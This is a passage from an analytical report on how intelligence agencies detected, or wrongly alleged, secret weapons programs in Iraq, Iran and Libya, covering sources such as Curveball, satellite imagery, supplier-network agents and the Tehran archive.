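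The apparent increase in truck movements may not have been real either. In March 2002 the United States began photographing suspect sites in Iraq much more often, but some analysts did not know this. They compared the new images with those from a period when satellites had barely covered some of the depots, and mistook the increase in photographs for an increase in activity.

The human and technical errors also reinforced each other. One CIA analyst told the commission that "much of the CW confidence was built on the BW confidence", meaning that Curveball's stories about biological weapons had made analysts more confident about the chemical ones. Analysts could instead have used the images to correct his account. Two foreign services noticed the wall across his trailers' route in 2001, but American analysts speculated that it was a temporary structure Iraq had put up to fool them. A CIA memorandum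 similarly explained the absence of any mobile laboratories by saying that "years of fruitless searches by UNSCOM indicate they are well hidden", reasoning by which no search could have shown that the laboratories did not exist.

### How the false reports survived

The CIA's best guess was that Curveball lied to win permanent asylum. An operations officer noticed that he became less helpful once he had the right to stay in Germany. Other sources may have wanted money, importance or a war against Saddam Hussein. One defector, a chemist, had taken his stories to two other intelligence services before he reached the CIA. He claimed that Iraq had built a combined nuclear, biological and chemical weapon. Analysts recognized that claim as absurd but accepted some of his others.

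Motive explains only part of the problem. The Butler review put more weight on the length of the reporting chains than on over-reliance on exiles and dissidents, which it rejected as a major cause of Britain's errors. MI6 generally had no agents with first-hand knowledge of the weapons programs, so its sources asked other people, who sometimes asked others. Even an honest agent could pass on a rumor, and the analyst who read the report might not know it was one. MI6 later doubted one link in the chain behind the British claim that Iraq could use some chemical and biological weapons within 45 minutes.

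The chains also hid how few witnesses there were. The American estimate attributed its claims about mobile laboratories to "multiple sensitive sources", although about 97 percent of the reports came from Curveball. The commission noted that the steady flow of reports in the president's daily briefing similarly seemed to confirm one another, even when they all came from one person.

The shortage of good sources made agencies less selective. UN inspectors had provided most of the reliable information on Iraq until they left in December 1998, and by 2002 governments badly wanted replacements. That September, MI6 rushed out a report from an untested source, which reassured the people drafting the government's dossier. MI6 kept the report from the defense ministry experts best placed to judge it, and withdrew it the following July. Budget cuts in the 1990s had also led MI6 to put the officers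 who checked reports under the team leaders responsible for producing them.

Better checks would have caught many of these errors, and some of those checks required no access to Iraq. The CIA had copies of documents about a supposed Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger for months before it examined them properly. The IAEA saw almost at once that they were forgeries. One mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The wall that contradicted Curveball's account was already visible in 2001, and someone could have asked him about it in a direct interview. Checking his travel records and reaching his former supervisors would have been much harder while Saddam Hussein was in power.

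He would have passed some ordinary tests. MI6 established that he had worked in an area where he could have learned the kind of thing he reported, analysts found his designs technically plausible, and he named particular places. His reports were specific enough for the coding rule and fail it only because they were false, which analysts could not assume in 2002. The reports therefore belong in the separate record of false alarms.

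UN inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002 and tested the claim in the most direct way, by visiting the sites. They searched places that governments had linked to the mobile laboratories, took samples and checked trucks at random, but found nothing to support it. The Butler review expressed surprise that officials did not reconsider their intelligence in early 2003 as these negative results accumulated.

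## Iran's enrichment plants and weapon design work

Iran joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970 and began secret work on uranium centrifuges in 1985. Two years later it obtained centrifuge drawings through the supply network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. Outsiders later discovered an enrichment plant at Natanz, a second one under a mountain at Fordow, and a project to design a nuclear warhead. American intelligence probably found Natanz before the Iranian exile group that people often credit with the discovery. An insider seems to have mattered more at Fordow, where satellite images could show the digging but not what the tunnels were for.

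### Who found Natanz

On 14 August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI) held a press conference in Washington and named two secret nuclear sites, Natanz and Arak. The NCRI is the political arm of the People's Mujahedin (MEK), a movement that had fought the Iranian government from bases in Iraq and that the United States listed at the time as a terrorist organization. The NCRI said its information came from its own network inside Iran.

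Jeffrey Lewis, an American nonproliferation scholar, rejected the group's claim in Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006). His main evidence was a December 2002 article by Mark Hibbs, a journalist who covered the nuclear trade. Western officials had told Hibbs that American analysts had suspected an enrichment plant at Natanz for about a year, partly because of detailed reconnaissance images and information about Iran's purchases. About six months before the article, the United States had given the IAEA the site's exact coordinates, and a few of the agency's staff had examined commercial satellite photographs. Mohamed ElBaradei, who then led the IAEA, confirmed the six-month figure that December.

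These dates are approximate. Hibbs published on 23 December, so "about six months" points to late June, roughly seven weeks before the press conference. If the IAEA received the coordinates two months later than his sources said, the exiles spoke first. But American suspicions went back to late 2001, so the dates would have to be off by much more for the exiles to have told Washington about the plant first.

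The NCRI also described Natanz, an enrichment plant, as a site for producing nuclear fuel. Lewis thinks that someone leaked the American findings to the group, which then got the details wrong. The mistake is weaker evidence for this than he suggests, because enrichment is one step in making reactor fuel, and a builder or clerk in Iran could have confused the two as easily as someone relaying the American findings. The group had also named Kalaye Electric, a Tehran company, as a front for the project, and inspectors later found that Iran had tested centrifuges there.

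John Negroponte, a former US director of national intelligence, later told PBS that Iran had admitted its enrichment work only after "sources inside of Iran who are opposed to the regime" revealed it. The remark appeared to support the NCRI, which put out a press release about it. Lewis (2007), in *NCRI Still Didn't Discover Natanz*, replied that the remark was offhand and that Negroponte had taken the intelligence post only in April 2005. The date does not settle much, since Negroponte could have read the files afterwards. But his words could just as well describe how Natanz became public as how Washington learned of it.

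Other officials contradicted the group. George Tenet, who ran the CIA in 2002, said in 2004 that it was "flat wrong" to think American intelligence had been surprised. Unnamed officials told Newsweek in 2005 that classified reports from other sources had contained all the MEK's major revelations before the group announced them. These officials had reputations to protect, especially after the failure in Iraq. Hibbs's article is better evidence because it appeared before the argument over credit developed and because ElBaradei, who did not work for the American government, supported part of its account.

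None of this shows where the NCRI got its information. A sympathizer in Iran could have noticed the same construction that American satellites photographed. The other common account is that a foreign intelligence service gave the group the information. An adviser to Reza Pahlavi, the exiled son of Iran's last shah, told The New Yorker in 2006 that a friendly government had given it to more than one opposition group, and many people suspect Israel. Neither account identifies a person with authorized access to the plant, so the NCRI does not count as an insider source.

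There may have been an insider in the supply network instead. In *The One Percent Doctrine*, the journalist Ron Suskind reported that US intelligence had recruited Urs Tinner, a member of Khan's network, in the 1990s and left him in place to identify customers. Lewis thought this completed the explanation. Such an agent counts as an insider under the broad definition because he had access to a supplier. But knowing that Iran had bought centrifuge technology did not mean knowing where it would install the machines, and the purchasing information in Hibbs's article could also have come from intercepted messages or customs records.

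This report therefore credits technical intelligence with finding Natanz, with medium certainty. The press conference made the site public.

### What inspectors found at Natanz and Kalaye Electric

The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, published commercial satellite photographs of Natanz in December 2002. It judged that the site was most likely a gas centrifuge plant and probably not a fuel fabrication plant. According to Lewis, the institute's Corey Hinderstein was the first to publicly identify it as a centrifuge plant.

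The press conference still helped the IAEA. When ElBaradei asked Iranian officials about Natanz in September 2002, he cited the news reports, so he did not have to reveal what the Americans had told his staff. He visited in February 2003 and saw a pilot plant with about 160 assembled centrifuges, next to underground halls meant for some 50,000 more.

Building the plant in secret was not clearly a violation, because under the rules Iran then followed, it did not have to give the IAEA a plant's design until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Iran said it had developed the centrifuges without testing them on uranium. Doing so without telling the agency would have broken Iran's inspection agreement.

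Environmental sampling disproved Iran's account. Swabs that inspectors took at Natanz in the first half of 2003 carried particles of highly enriched uranium. The inspectors also wanted to sample Kalaye Electric, but Iran refused until August, and by then workers had substantially renovated the building. The swabs taken there still contained enriched uranium. In October, Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges at Kalaye Electric with uranium gas in 1999 and 2002.

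As in Iraq, explaining the particles was harder than finding them. Some came from uranium enriched far beyond any level Iran had declared, which raised the possibility of another hidden plant. Iran said it had bought used centrifuge parts that arrived contaminated. In 2005 Pakistan let the IAEA examine similar components, and the results largely supported Iran's explanation.

### Fordow before Iran declared it

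On 21 September 2009, Iran told the IAEA in a letter that it was building a second enrichment plant. Four days later, at a summit in Pittsburgh, President Barack Obama announced that the plant was near Qom and that Iran had been building it secretly for years. He said the United States, Britain and France had presented detailed evidence to the IAEA the day before.

Iran therefore disclosed the plant first, but the other governments already knew about it. American officials told reporters they had watched the site for several years and had waited to disclose it until they were confident it was for centrifuges. They believed Iran had written to the IAEA only because it had learned that the plant had been discovered. Brown accused Iran of years of deception and Sarkozy threatened sanctions, but neither described how his country's intelligence services had found the plant.

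Satellites could show the construction at Fordow from the start. *Iran's real fortification at Pickaxe Mountain is doubt* (Croucher, 2026) reports an American general's account of two Defense Department specialists who closely watched Iran dig there. But Iran had many military tunnels, and a tunnel into a mountain might hold missiles or ammunition, so someone still had to establish that this one was for enrichment.

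That person may have been Alireza Akbari, a former deputy defense minister whom Iran executed as a British spy in January 2023. According to USIP, an American institute that studies conflict, he had worked with British intelligence since 2004 and reportedly revealed that the underground military site at Fordow was a nuclear facility. British officials told their Israeli counterparts in 2008 that they had identified the plant through a source inside the Iranian government, according to Arab News's summary of a New York Times investigation.

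The evidence against Akbari is weaker than these accounts suggest. The Irish Times' *Executed British mole was key to eliminating any doubts* (2023), a reprint of the New York Times investigation, attributes part of the story to two Iranians with links to the Revolutionary Guards, who had an interest in justifying the execution. The BBC's Persian service released a recording in which Akbari said that interrogators had tortured him for 3,500 hours and forced him to confess falsely. The original investigation notes that Britain has never publicly acknowledged that he was its spy, although Arab News writes that British officials "admitted" it.

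The claim that some British agent existed has better support. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iranian Official Executed for Espionage Leaked Information About Fordo Plant* notes that The New York Times reported in September 2019, more than three years before the execution, that the source on Fordow was a British spy.

Most likely, satellites recorded the digging first, a British agent explained its purpose by 2008, and American, British and French analysts then assembled the case they took to the IAEA. The count therefore lists the first source as a recruited agent, with low certainty. It does not classify Akbari as a volunteer because public accounts do not establish that he offered his services unprompted. If American analysts had worked out the plant's purpose from images or intercepted messages before the British told them, the first source would be technical intelligence.

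How long the site went undetected depends on when construction began. Iran said it started in the second half of 2007. The IAEA examined satellite images and found building work between 2002 and 2004, and again from 2006. Detection in 2008 would have come six years after the first work at the site, or two years after work resumed.

Iran and the IAEA also disagreed about whether Iran had declared Fordow late. In 2003 Iran had agreed to tell the IAEA about a new plant as soon as it decided to build one, but in 2007 it announced that it was returning to the older rule. FAS's *The Revelation of Fordow+10* explains that, by Iran's reading, it could wait until six months before nuclear material entered the building. The IAEA did not accept that Iran could change the rule on its own.

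Ivan Oelrich and Ivanka Barzashka, analysts at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), argued that the timing did not prove that Iran meant to deceive the agency, though it raised troubling questions. They were more interested in the plant's size. FAS's *Figuring Out Fordow* summarizes their view that the plant was far too small to fuel power stations and too small to be of great use for making bombs. Fordow would make more sense if it were one of several secret plants and outsiders had found only this one. Iran assured the IAEA that it had no others, then announced days later that it would build ten more.

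Outsiders have not found a network of such plants, and Fordow's size may have another explanation. Documents that Israel took from Tehran in 2018 show that Iran originally planned the site as part of its weapons project, to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one or two bombs a year.

### The warhead documents and the Tehran archive

That project was the Amad Plan, a coordinated effort to develop nuclear warheads. Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a physicist and Revolutionary Guards officer, ran it from the late 1990s until Iran's leaders halted it in 2003. In 2004 the United States obtained more than a thousand pages of electronic documents about it, and American officials showed some of them to the IAEA the following year. The documents described a process for converting uranium, tests of high explosives and detonators, and a redesign of the nose of the Shahab-3 missile to carry what looked like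 a nuclear warhead.

Iran called the documents forgeries. It pointed out that electronic files are easy to fabricate and that these lacked the secrecy markings expected on such sensitive papers. The American journalist Gareth Porter also objected that the drawings showed the missile with an old type of nose cone, although Iran was replacing it with a different shape, which it flew in August 2004. He thought a forger outside the program had not known about the change.

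The nose cone is a reasonable ground for suspecting the documents, but they could still be authentic. Engineers who started work on a warhead around 2002 would have used the missile that existed then, and people on a secret project might not have known about a new design elsewhere in the missile industry. Iran also confirmed that some of the people, organizations and purchases in the documents were real, but denied that they had anything to do with nuclear weapons. In 2011 the IAEA judged the information credible overall because it was consistent with material from more than ten countries and from the agency's own investigations. Those countries' reports may not all have been independent of one another, a problem that had already misled analysts over Iraq.

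The origin of the documents is as uncertain as that of the NCRI's information. In one account, the source was an Iranian businessman who worked for German intelligence, and his wife carried the files to Turkey after Iran arrested him. Karsten Voigt, a German foreign ministry official, instead linked the documents to the MEK and told Porter that German intelligence had doubted the source. An American official described a stolen laptop to the press, which could fit either account. An insider made the first detection if the businessman had authorized access to the project, or if he got the files from someone who had such access and wanted them to reach the West, but not if he or the MEK only passed on stolen files.

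In December 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had pursued coordinated activities relevant to a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003, but that these had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of some technical skills. The argument continued, and Arms Control Law's *Technical and Diplomatic Analysis of the IAEA PMD Report* (2015) recommended commentaries by Robert Kelley, who had inspected South Africa's bomb program, and Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA. It called them "a breath of fresh air" after most think tank writing on the subject.

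Much stronger evidence came from the archive. On the night of 31 January 2018, agents of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, broke into a warehouse in southern Tehran, cut open safes and took about 50,000 pages and 163 compact discs. The files included photographs, schedules, correspondence and a plan for five warheads. Iran dismissed these as fakes too, but such a large and consistent collection would have been far harder to forge than the 2004 documents. Under the coding rule, the archive counts as stolen material. Israel has not explained how it learned about the warehouse, so an insider may have given it the address.

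The IAEA also found physical evidence that could not have come from forged documents. In 2019 and 2020 its inspectors found traces of processed uranium in samples from a Tehran warehouse that Israel's prime minister had publicly named and from two sites that Iran had never declared, Varamin and Marivan. In May 2025 the agency concluded that Varamin, Marivan and a third location had been part of an undeclared, structured nuclear program that lasted until the early 2000s.

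| Hidden activity | Start | First detection | First source | Lag | Lag from 1985 | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz enrichment plant | About 2001 | Late 2001 to mid-2002 | Technical intelligence, with purchasing information | About 1 year | 16 to 17 years | Medium |
| Fordow enrichment plant | 2002, then again from 2006 | By 2008 | Recruited agent, according to press accounts | 2 to 6 years | 23 years | Low |
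| Amad Plan | Late 1990s | 2004 | Unidentified human source, possibly an insider | About 5 years | 19 years | Low |

The detection lags are short when measured from the start of construction at each site, because large excavations are visible from above. But before Natanz, Iran had worked on centrifuges for 16 years in ordinary workshops, where satellites could not detect the work. If Tinner did tell the CIA about Iran's purchases in the 1990s, a recruited agent shortened the time the work went undetected by several years, but the public record does not show how specific his information was. The Amad documents reached Washington only after Iran had halted the plan.

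### Pickaxe Mountain and the missing uranium

Israeli and American forces bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that nuclear sites came under attack again in the war that began on 28 February 2026. Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since June 2025. In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council, where Russia and China can veto any sanctions. In November, Iran told the agency that it could not discuss inspections while the United States was threatening new attacks, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

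The most urgent question concerns the 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent that the IAEA estimates Iran held when the bombing started. With further enrichment, it could supply as many as ten bombs. Inspectors are supposed to check such material every month, but the United States, Britain, France and Germany complained on 19 November that the agency had lost track of it for a year and a half (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

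The IAEA's statements on the uranium are hard to reconcile. In July 2026 its director general, Rafael Grossi, gave his "overall impression" that the material was still at Iran's nuclear facilities and said the agency knew where it was and how much there was, according to Xinhua's *国际原子能机构：尚未获准进入伊朗核设施* (2026). In a report that EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) dates to 1 September, the agency said it could not establish the stockpile's current size, composition or location. Grossi was probably giving a judgment based on prewar records and satellite images, while the report dealt with what inspectors could verify.

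Satellites can at least show which tunnels Iran is protecting. In *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*, Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso examined images from November 2025 and found that Iran had reopened one entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan and built thick barriers that would stop a cruise missile from flying straight in. They considered this tunnel the best candidate for holding something extremely valuable, possibly the uranium. They also suspected that Iran had moved some enriched uranium from Natanz to tunnels dug nearby in 2007. The uranium's containers fit in a car, and the images showed cars outside the Isfahan tunnel but not what anyone was carrying.

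Those 2007 tunnels are at Pickaxe Mountain, two kilometers south of Natanz, where Iran is building a second, larger underground complex. In 2020 Iran announced that it would assemble centrifuges there. *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, used six years of radar images to follow the work. A radar satellite sends pulses to the ground and records how strongly they bounce back, so flat desert looks dark and hard surfaces such as walls and roads look bright. Analysts can compare passes to see where the site has changed, even at night or through cloud.

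The radar showed heavy construction until April 2024, then a quieter period, and then more road activity from January 2026 than at any earlier time. Photographs from that summer showed new concrete around the entrances and shrinking heaps of excavated rock. CSIS inferred that workers had largely finished digging and were probably building inside the mountain.

Israeli intelligence has reportedly told the United States that Iran moved centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain in the autumn of 2025. CSIS could neither confirm nor refute this. It doubted that the plant could enrich uranium yet, because construction was continuing and images showed only construction vehicles. The plant's depth is also uncertain, because some estimates of 80 to 100 meters rely on the volume of excavated rock, which would be about the same whether the tunnels ran up, down or straight ahead.

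Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, has said that satellite images cannot show what the site is for and that inspectors should check it, but his government has not let them in. In September, Grossi reported movement around the mountain but said his inspectors did not know what was happening inside, according to Ynet's *IAEA detects new activity at Iran’s fortified Pickaxe Mountain nuclear site* (2026). President Donald Trump said on 26 November that the United States had not recently seen "any real activity" there, but he threatened to bomb it if he ordered new strikes.

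*Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat* (Cook, 2026) also reports that analysts at the Institute for Science and International Security found a new tunnel complex near Behjatabad, halfway between Pickaxe Mountain and Isfahan, less than a year after visible work began in December 2025. They could not rule out a nuclear purpose, while another analyst thought it looked like a missile base. Fordow's purpose had been similarly unclear in its early years.

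Iran also declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan to the IAEA on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. The IAEA still does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe it is in the Isfahan tunnels. The count excludes the plant because its starting date is unknown and nobody has established whether foreign intelligence had already found it.

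A person with access could answer questions about these sites that satellites cannot. In *CSIS Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals Possible Signs of Renewed Nuclear Activity*, Rodgers infers from the precision and breadth of the June 2025 strikes that American and Israeli intelligence had deeply penetrated Iran's nuclear and military programs. Iran arrested more than 700 people that month on accusations of spying for Israel, and in September it executed two men it accused of meeting Mossad.

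In November 2026 the United States offered up to $20 million and possible relocation for information about Iran's nuclear program, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Offers $20 Million Reward for Info on Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2026). Iran complained about the offer in a letter to the IAEA. The money might persuade someone who knows where the uranium is to risk reporting it, but it also gives people a reason to invent a location, as the hope of asylum led Curveball to invent mobile laboratories. While Iran keeps inspectors out, a false report about the inside of a tunnel would be hard to disprove.

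## Libya's nuclear program and the chemical weapons it kept back

On 19 December 2003 Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons. It had itself approached Britain nine months earlier, but it acknowledged its nuclear weapons program only after American and British intelligence services had helped stop a shipment of parts. Both services had by then penetrated the network that sold Libya its centrifuges, reportedly with the help of a Swiss engineer at one of the network's factories. Libya also left some chemical weapons out of its declaration, and no outsider is known to have found them before Muammar Gaddafi's government fell in 2011.

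### What A. Q. Khan sold to Libya

Gaddafi took power in 1969 and began looking for a bomb the next year. Libyan envoys asked China, Pakistan and India to sell them one, and all three refused, according to the book chapter *They Will Laugh at Us*. Libya ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975, and IAEA safeguards took effect there in 1980. But Libya declared only 1,000 of the 2,263 tonnes of uranium concentrate it imported from Niger between 1978 and 1981. In 1984 it violated the safeguards by carrying out plutonium experiments at its Soviet-built research reactor.

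A. Q. Khan brought centrifuge designs home to Pakistan from the Netherlands in the 1970s. He refused to supply Libya in 1984 because it lacked the capacity to use them, and Libya tried again in 1995. Hansen (2011), in *Intelligence and Nuclear Proliferation*, reports that Khan's network delivered 20 centrifuges and parts for more in 1997, and reached a final agreement for the full program in 2000. By 2002 Libya also had a bomb design. According to Democracy Now!'s *Libyan Arms Designs Traced Back to China* (2004), some of the design papers were in Chinese and gave step-by-step instructions for assembling an implosion bomb that could fit on a large missile.

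Scholars disagree about how far Libya could have got with these purchases. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer called the project "a plan" rather than a program. *They Will Laugh at Us* quotes this description but objects that Libya's leaders thought they were only a few years from a weapon. Much of the equipment sat in storage. Parts for a uranium conversion plant began to arrive in 1986 without assembly instructions, and the Libyans did not put the plant together until 1998. Satellites can photograph little of the equipment stored in crates, but the suppliers were easier to watch because they had to make and ship the machines.

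### Inside the supply network

Urs Tinner supervised the production of centrifuge parts for Khan's network at a Malaysian factory. Hansen, a former American intelligence official, writes that in 2000 the CIA reportedly recruited a Swiss businessman whose information helped lead to the seizure of parts bound for Libya. Hansen does not name him. The description fits Tinner, although Suskind dated Tinner's recruitment to the 1990s. According to the NZ Herald, Tinner said on Swiss television that he had tipped off American intelligence about the shipment.

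Tinner had a reason to make that claim, since he was suspected of supplying the network with equipment and know-how. The Swiss government cancelled the criminal case in 2007 and destroyed the files, so the best way to check his story is gone. Tenet, the CIA's director, gave the story some support in 2004 when he said that American spies had penetrated the network in "a series of daring operations over several years", though he identified no one.

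A supplier's employee may not know who the customer is. Johan Meyer, a South African engineer who built part of the system, admitted knowing that it was for a nuclear plant, but his lawyer told the Los Angeles Times, in *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*, that Meyer did not know it was for Libya. OODA Loop's *A Tale of Nuclear Proliferation* summarizes an account in which the CIA had penetrated the Malaysian factory and satellites then tracked five containers from there to Dubai. In that account, the network relabeled the parts in Dubai as used machinery and put them on a German-owned ship, the BBC China. If that account is right, a person identified the cargo and satellites helped to follow it.

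The CIA could have acted earlier. Tobey (2017), in *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case*, explains the agency's dilemma, which was that stopping a sale would mean losing its view of the rest of the network. Collins and Frantz, in *Fallout*, charge that the CIA let Khan sell nuclear technology for decades. The CIA's waiting makes the date of first detection harder to establish, though it does not change that date. The agency has not revealed when it first had specific evidence about Libya, but it had some by the morning of 25 September 2003, when Tenet showed Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, copies of stolen blueprints and told him which countries had bought them.

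### From the March approach to the December announcement

Tobey, who served on President George W. Bush's National Security Council staff, reconstructed the talks from memoirs and interviews with nine former American, British and IAEA officials. His account therefore includes little from the Libyan side, and some of the interviewees were describing their own success.

| Date in 2003 | What happened |
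|---|---|
| 20–21 March | A British intelligence officer brings Tenet a message from Gaddafi's son Saif and Musa Kusa, Libya's foreign intelligence chief, who want to "clear the air" about weapons |
| Mid-April | Kusa says that Libya has broken almost every arms control treaty it signed, but does not mention verification |
| Early September | Gaddafi objects to inspections but says that "visits" by experts might be acceptable |
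| 3 October | The BBC China docks at Taranto in Italy, where authorities remove five containers holding thousands of centrifuge parts |
| 7 October | A British officer confronts the Libyans with the seizure, and they agree to a visit |
| 19–29 October | American and British experts visit but get incomplete answers, above all on nuclear work |
| Late November | The CIA and MI6 present more evidence of the nuclear program |
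| 1–12 December | On a second visit, Libya admits to a nuclear weapons program, bomb design materials from Khan, 25 tons of mustard agent and some nerve agent |
| 16 December | Negotiators in London agree on what Libya will say in public |
| 19 December | Libya makes the announcement |

During the October visit, the Libyan staff did not seem to know who had authorized the foreigners' visit, and some appeared to suspect that Gaddafi was testing their loyalty. The visitors won a few grudging concessions by packing their bags and threatening to leave. The staff held back even though Gaddafi had permitted them to talk, so it is not surprising that no one in the program is known to have reported it without permission.

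### Did the seizure change Libya's decision?

The timing suggests that the seizure mattered a great deal. Libya had talked for more than six months without agreeing to a visit, then agreed to one when Britain presented the evidence. A shipment of centrifuge parts was on its way throughout the last weeks of those talks. RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux* argues that the seizure showed Gaddafi how much the West knew and left him less room for manoeuvre. American officials quoted in DW's *German Ship Seized with Uranium-Making Parts for Libya* thought only that the seizure might have helped to sway him.

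However, Libya had opened the talks in March, long before anyone stopped the ship. Hansen thinks Gaddafi had probably already decided that he needed a new relationship with the rest of the world. The Libyans said that people who knew nothing of the talks had ordered the shipment before the talks began. This is plausible, since Washington kept the talks so secret that its secretary of state learned of them only in September. But Gaddafi had half a year to cancel the order or mention it, and the public record shows no sign that he did either.

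The Iraq War is a rival explanation. Vice President Dick Cheney liked to point out that Libya's announcement came days after American troops captured Saddam Hussein. But the capture, on 13 December, came the day after the experts' second visit ended, so it cannot explain what Libya admitted during that visit. *They Will Laugh at Us* argues that the capture made Gaddafi hesitate, and that he had needed assurance that he would not be punished for confessing. The chapter also finds that Libya repeatedly admitted only what the other side already knew.

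That finding suggests that Gaddafi probably wanted a settlement before October, but that the evidence from the supply network determined how much he had to disclose to get one. Three weeks after the seizure, Libya was still withholding nuclear information, and it opened up only after seeing more evidence.

The source in the network made the first detection, whether the seizure changed Gaddafi's decision or only the pace. If it changed his decision, the source also deserves credit for the disclosure. If it changed only the pace, the public disclosure was a self-declaration that would have come anyway. Kusa's remark in April was a confession of sorts, but it does not meet the coding rule because it identified no site, material or weapon.

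The count therefore credits the detection to a recruited agent at a supplier, with medium certainty. The lag from Libya's 1995 approach to Khan is five to eight years, depending on whether the agent reported on Libya soon after 2000 or only in 2003. Under the narrow definition, the case does not count as an insider detection.

### How Rabta came to light

Libya's chemical program also depended on foreign suppliers, many of them West German. In February 1989, West Germany's federal government gave parliament a chronological list of what its agencies had known, including the contents of secret intelligence reports (Bundesregierung, 1989). The list begins in April 1980, when West German intelligence, the BND, reported that East and West German experts were helping Libya develop a chemical weapons plant.

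The BND then put the plant in the wrong place twice. In 1983 it reported that a factory near Abu Kammash had been making mustard agent since 1981. It based this partly on a former employee of a German company, who it supposed had built the factory because he had spent a year in Libya and earned a lot of money. It withdrew the claim in October 1988. In early 1986 it pointed to the Tajura nuclear research center instead, but could not confirm that either. The Abu Kammash report was a false alarm, and the Tajura report probably was too.

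A much better lead had arrived in July 1985 from the West German embassy in Moscow. An unnamed source said that Imhausen, a chemical company in the Black Forest, had signed a contract in Hong Kong for a pharmaceutical plant, and that a German state-owned company was involved. Specialists on the project doubted that the plant was for Hong Kong, because the customer kept the site secret and wanted glass pipes instead of steel. The source mentioned Libya as the real destination.

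The BND replied that glass pipes were not a sign of poison gas and that many German companies could build such a plant. The licensing office found that Imhausen had not applied for any export permits, and it seems no one pursued the matter further. The source had been right about the company, the Hong Kong cover and Libya.

*Warnings of West German Involvement in Libya's Poison Gas Complex* (Helms 1989), a condensed English version of the list in the US Congressional Record, dates this tip to July 1984. That must be a mistake, since auditors later found that Imhausen had signed the contract in November 1984. The tip may have come from a worried specialist on the project, which would make the source an insider at a supplier. But the embassy described the information as conjecture, and the tip gave no location.

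Rabta, the real site, first appears in the list on 22 June 1987. A partner service, probably American, had told the BND that a factory there was almost finished and could make one to three tonnes of the nerve agent sarin a day. Six weeks later the BND concluded from images taken by SPOT, a commercial satellite, that the factory was very probably the weapons plant. The Los Angeles Times' *German Curbs Unlikely to Halt Toxic Weapons* credits American intelligence with discovering the plant, but how the Americans found it is not public.

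In October 1988 a partner service reported that Imhausen staff had helped start up the plant that August and had possibly repaired some damage. Satellite photographs could hardly show who employed the workers, so the intelligence probably also came from someone who had talked, either to an agent or on a monitored telephone.

Investigators obtained the supplier records last. By October 1988, West German investigators had concluded that they needed an informant to find a firm lead. In December, an informant gave them a folder of specifications, invoices and drawings for "Pharma 150", the project's cover name. Over the next month they collected 28 boxes of material from him and others. Some boxes contained brochures and old shoes, but one telex recorded a shipment of thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard agent, from Hong Kong to Libya. The papers also linked Imhausen to the planning of all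 30 buildings in the project.

Even so, the investigators could not show that anyone had broken the law. Exporting know-how for a chemical plant required no license, and Germans could legally help build a weapons factory abroad. Secrecy had also slowed the inquiry. The BND had "emphatically urged" the government not to investigate Imhausen openly, because that would expose its sources, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bonn Confirms Libya Poison Gas Plant*. Meanwhile, the BND heard that Imhausen had moved documents abroad after The New York Times wrote about Libyan chemical weapons in December 1987.

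Helms, a Republican senator, accused German officials of ignoring the warnings because their superiors did not want to hear accusations against exporters. The German government replied that the early reports were too vague to act on. Many were, but the 1985 tip named a company that the authorities could have audited, and they did not audit it until January 1989.

People inside the companies talked once investigators approached them. McCartney, writing in The Washington Post that month, relayed a German magazine's report that an Imhausen manager had told investigators who sold the blueprints. Years later, members of the German parliament asked whether a manager at Salzgitter, a state-owned company, had been in touch with the BND about Rabta at the time. Their question is not evidence that he had, but if he had, an insider at a supplier may have been reporting much earlier.

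This report therefore counts Rabta's first source as unknown, with low certainty. It dates the discovery to 1987, between two and three years after the November 1984 contract. If the Moscow tip was specific enough, the date would be 1985, less than a year after the contract, and the first source may have been an insider at a supplier.

### The chemical weapons Libya did not declare

When Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in early 2004, it declared nearly 25 tonnes of mustard agent and several thousand empty bombs, according to the OPCW's *Libya Completes Destruction of Its Category 1 Chemical Weapons* (2014). The Arms Control Association's *Last CW Materials Removed from Libya* also lists 1,390 tonnes of precursor chemicals. Bulldozers crushed the bombs within weeks. Rogelio Pfirter, who led the OPCW, praised Libya's "enormous effort" and said the country had never put its mustard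 agent into weapons, Fox News reported.

Libya began destroying its mustard agent in October 2010 but stopped in February 2011, when the destruction plant broke down. The uprising against Gaddafi began the same month. On 1 November 2011 the new authorities told the OPCW that they had found more of what they believed to be chemical weapons (OPCW 2011), and they formally declared them on 28 November. Inspectors came in January 2012 and verified more mustard agent. At Libya's request, they also examined some artillery shells and ruled that it had to declare those too (OPCW 2012). Libya made another declaration in February 2012.

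Accounts differ on whether the shells were loaded with agent. An OPCW spokesman said in January 2012 that they were not, according to CBS News' *Qaddafi had undeclared chemical weapon stockpile*. The OPCW's 2014 statement describes the hidden munitions as loaded with mustard, and it is probably more reliable because Libya had destroyed the munitions by then. If the 2014 statement is correct, Pfirter's assurance in 2004 was wrong.

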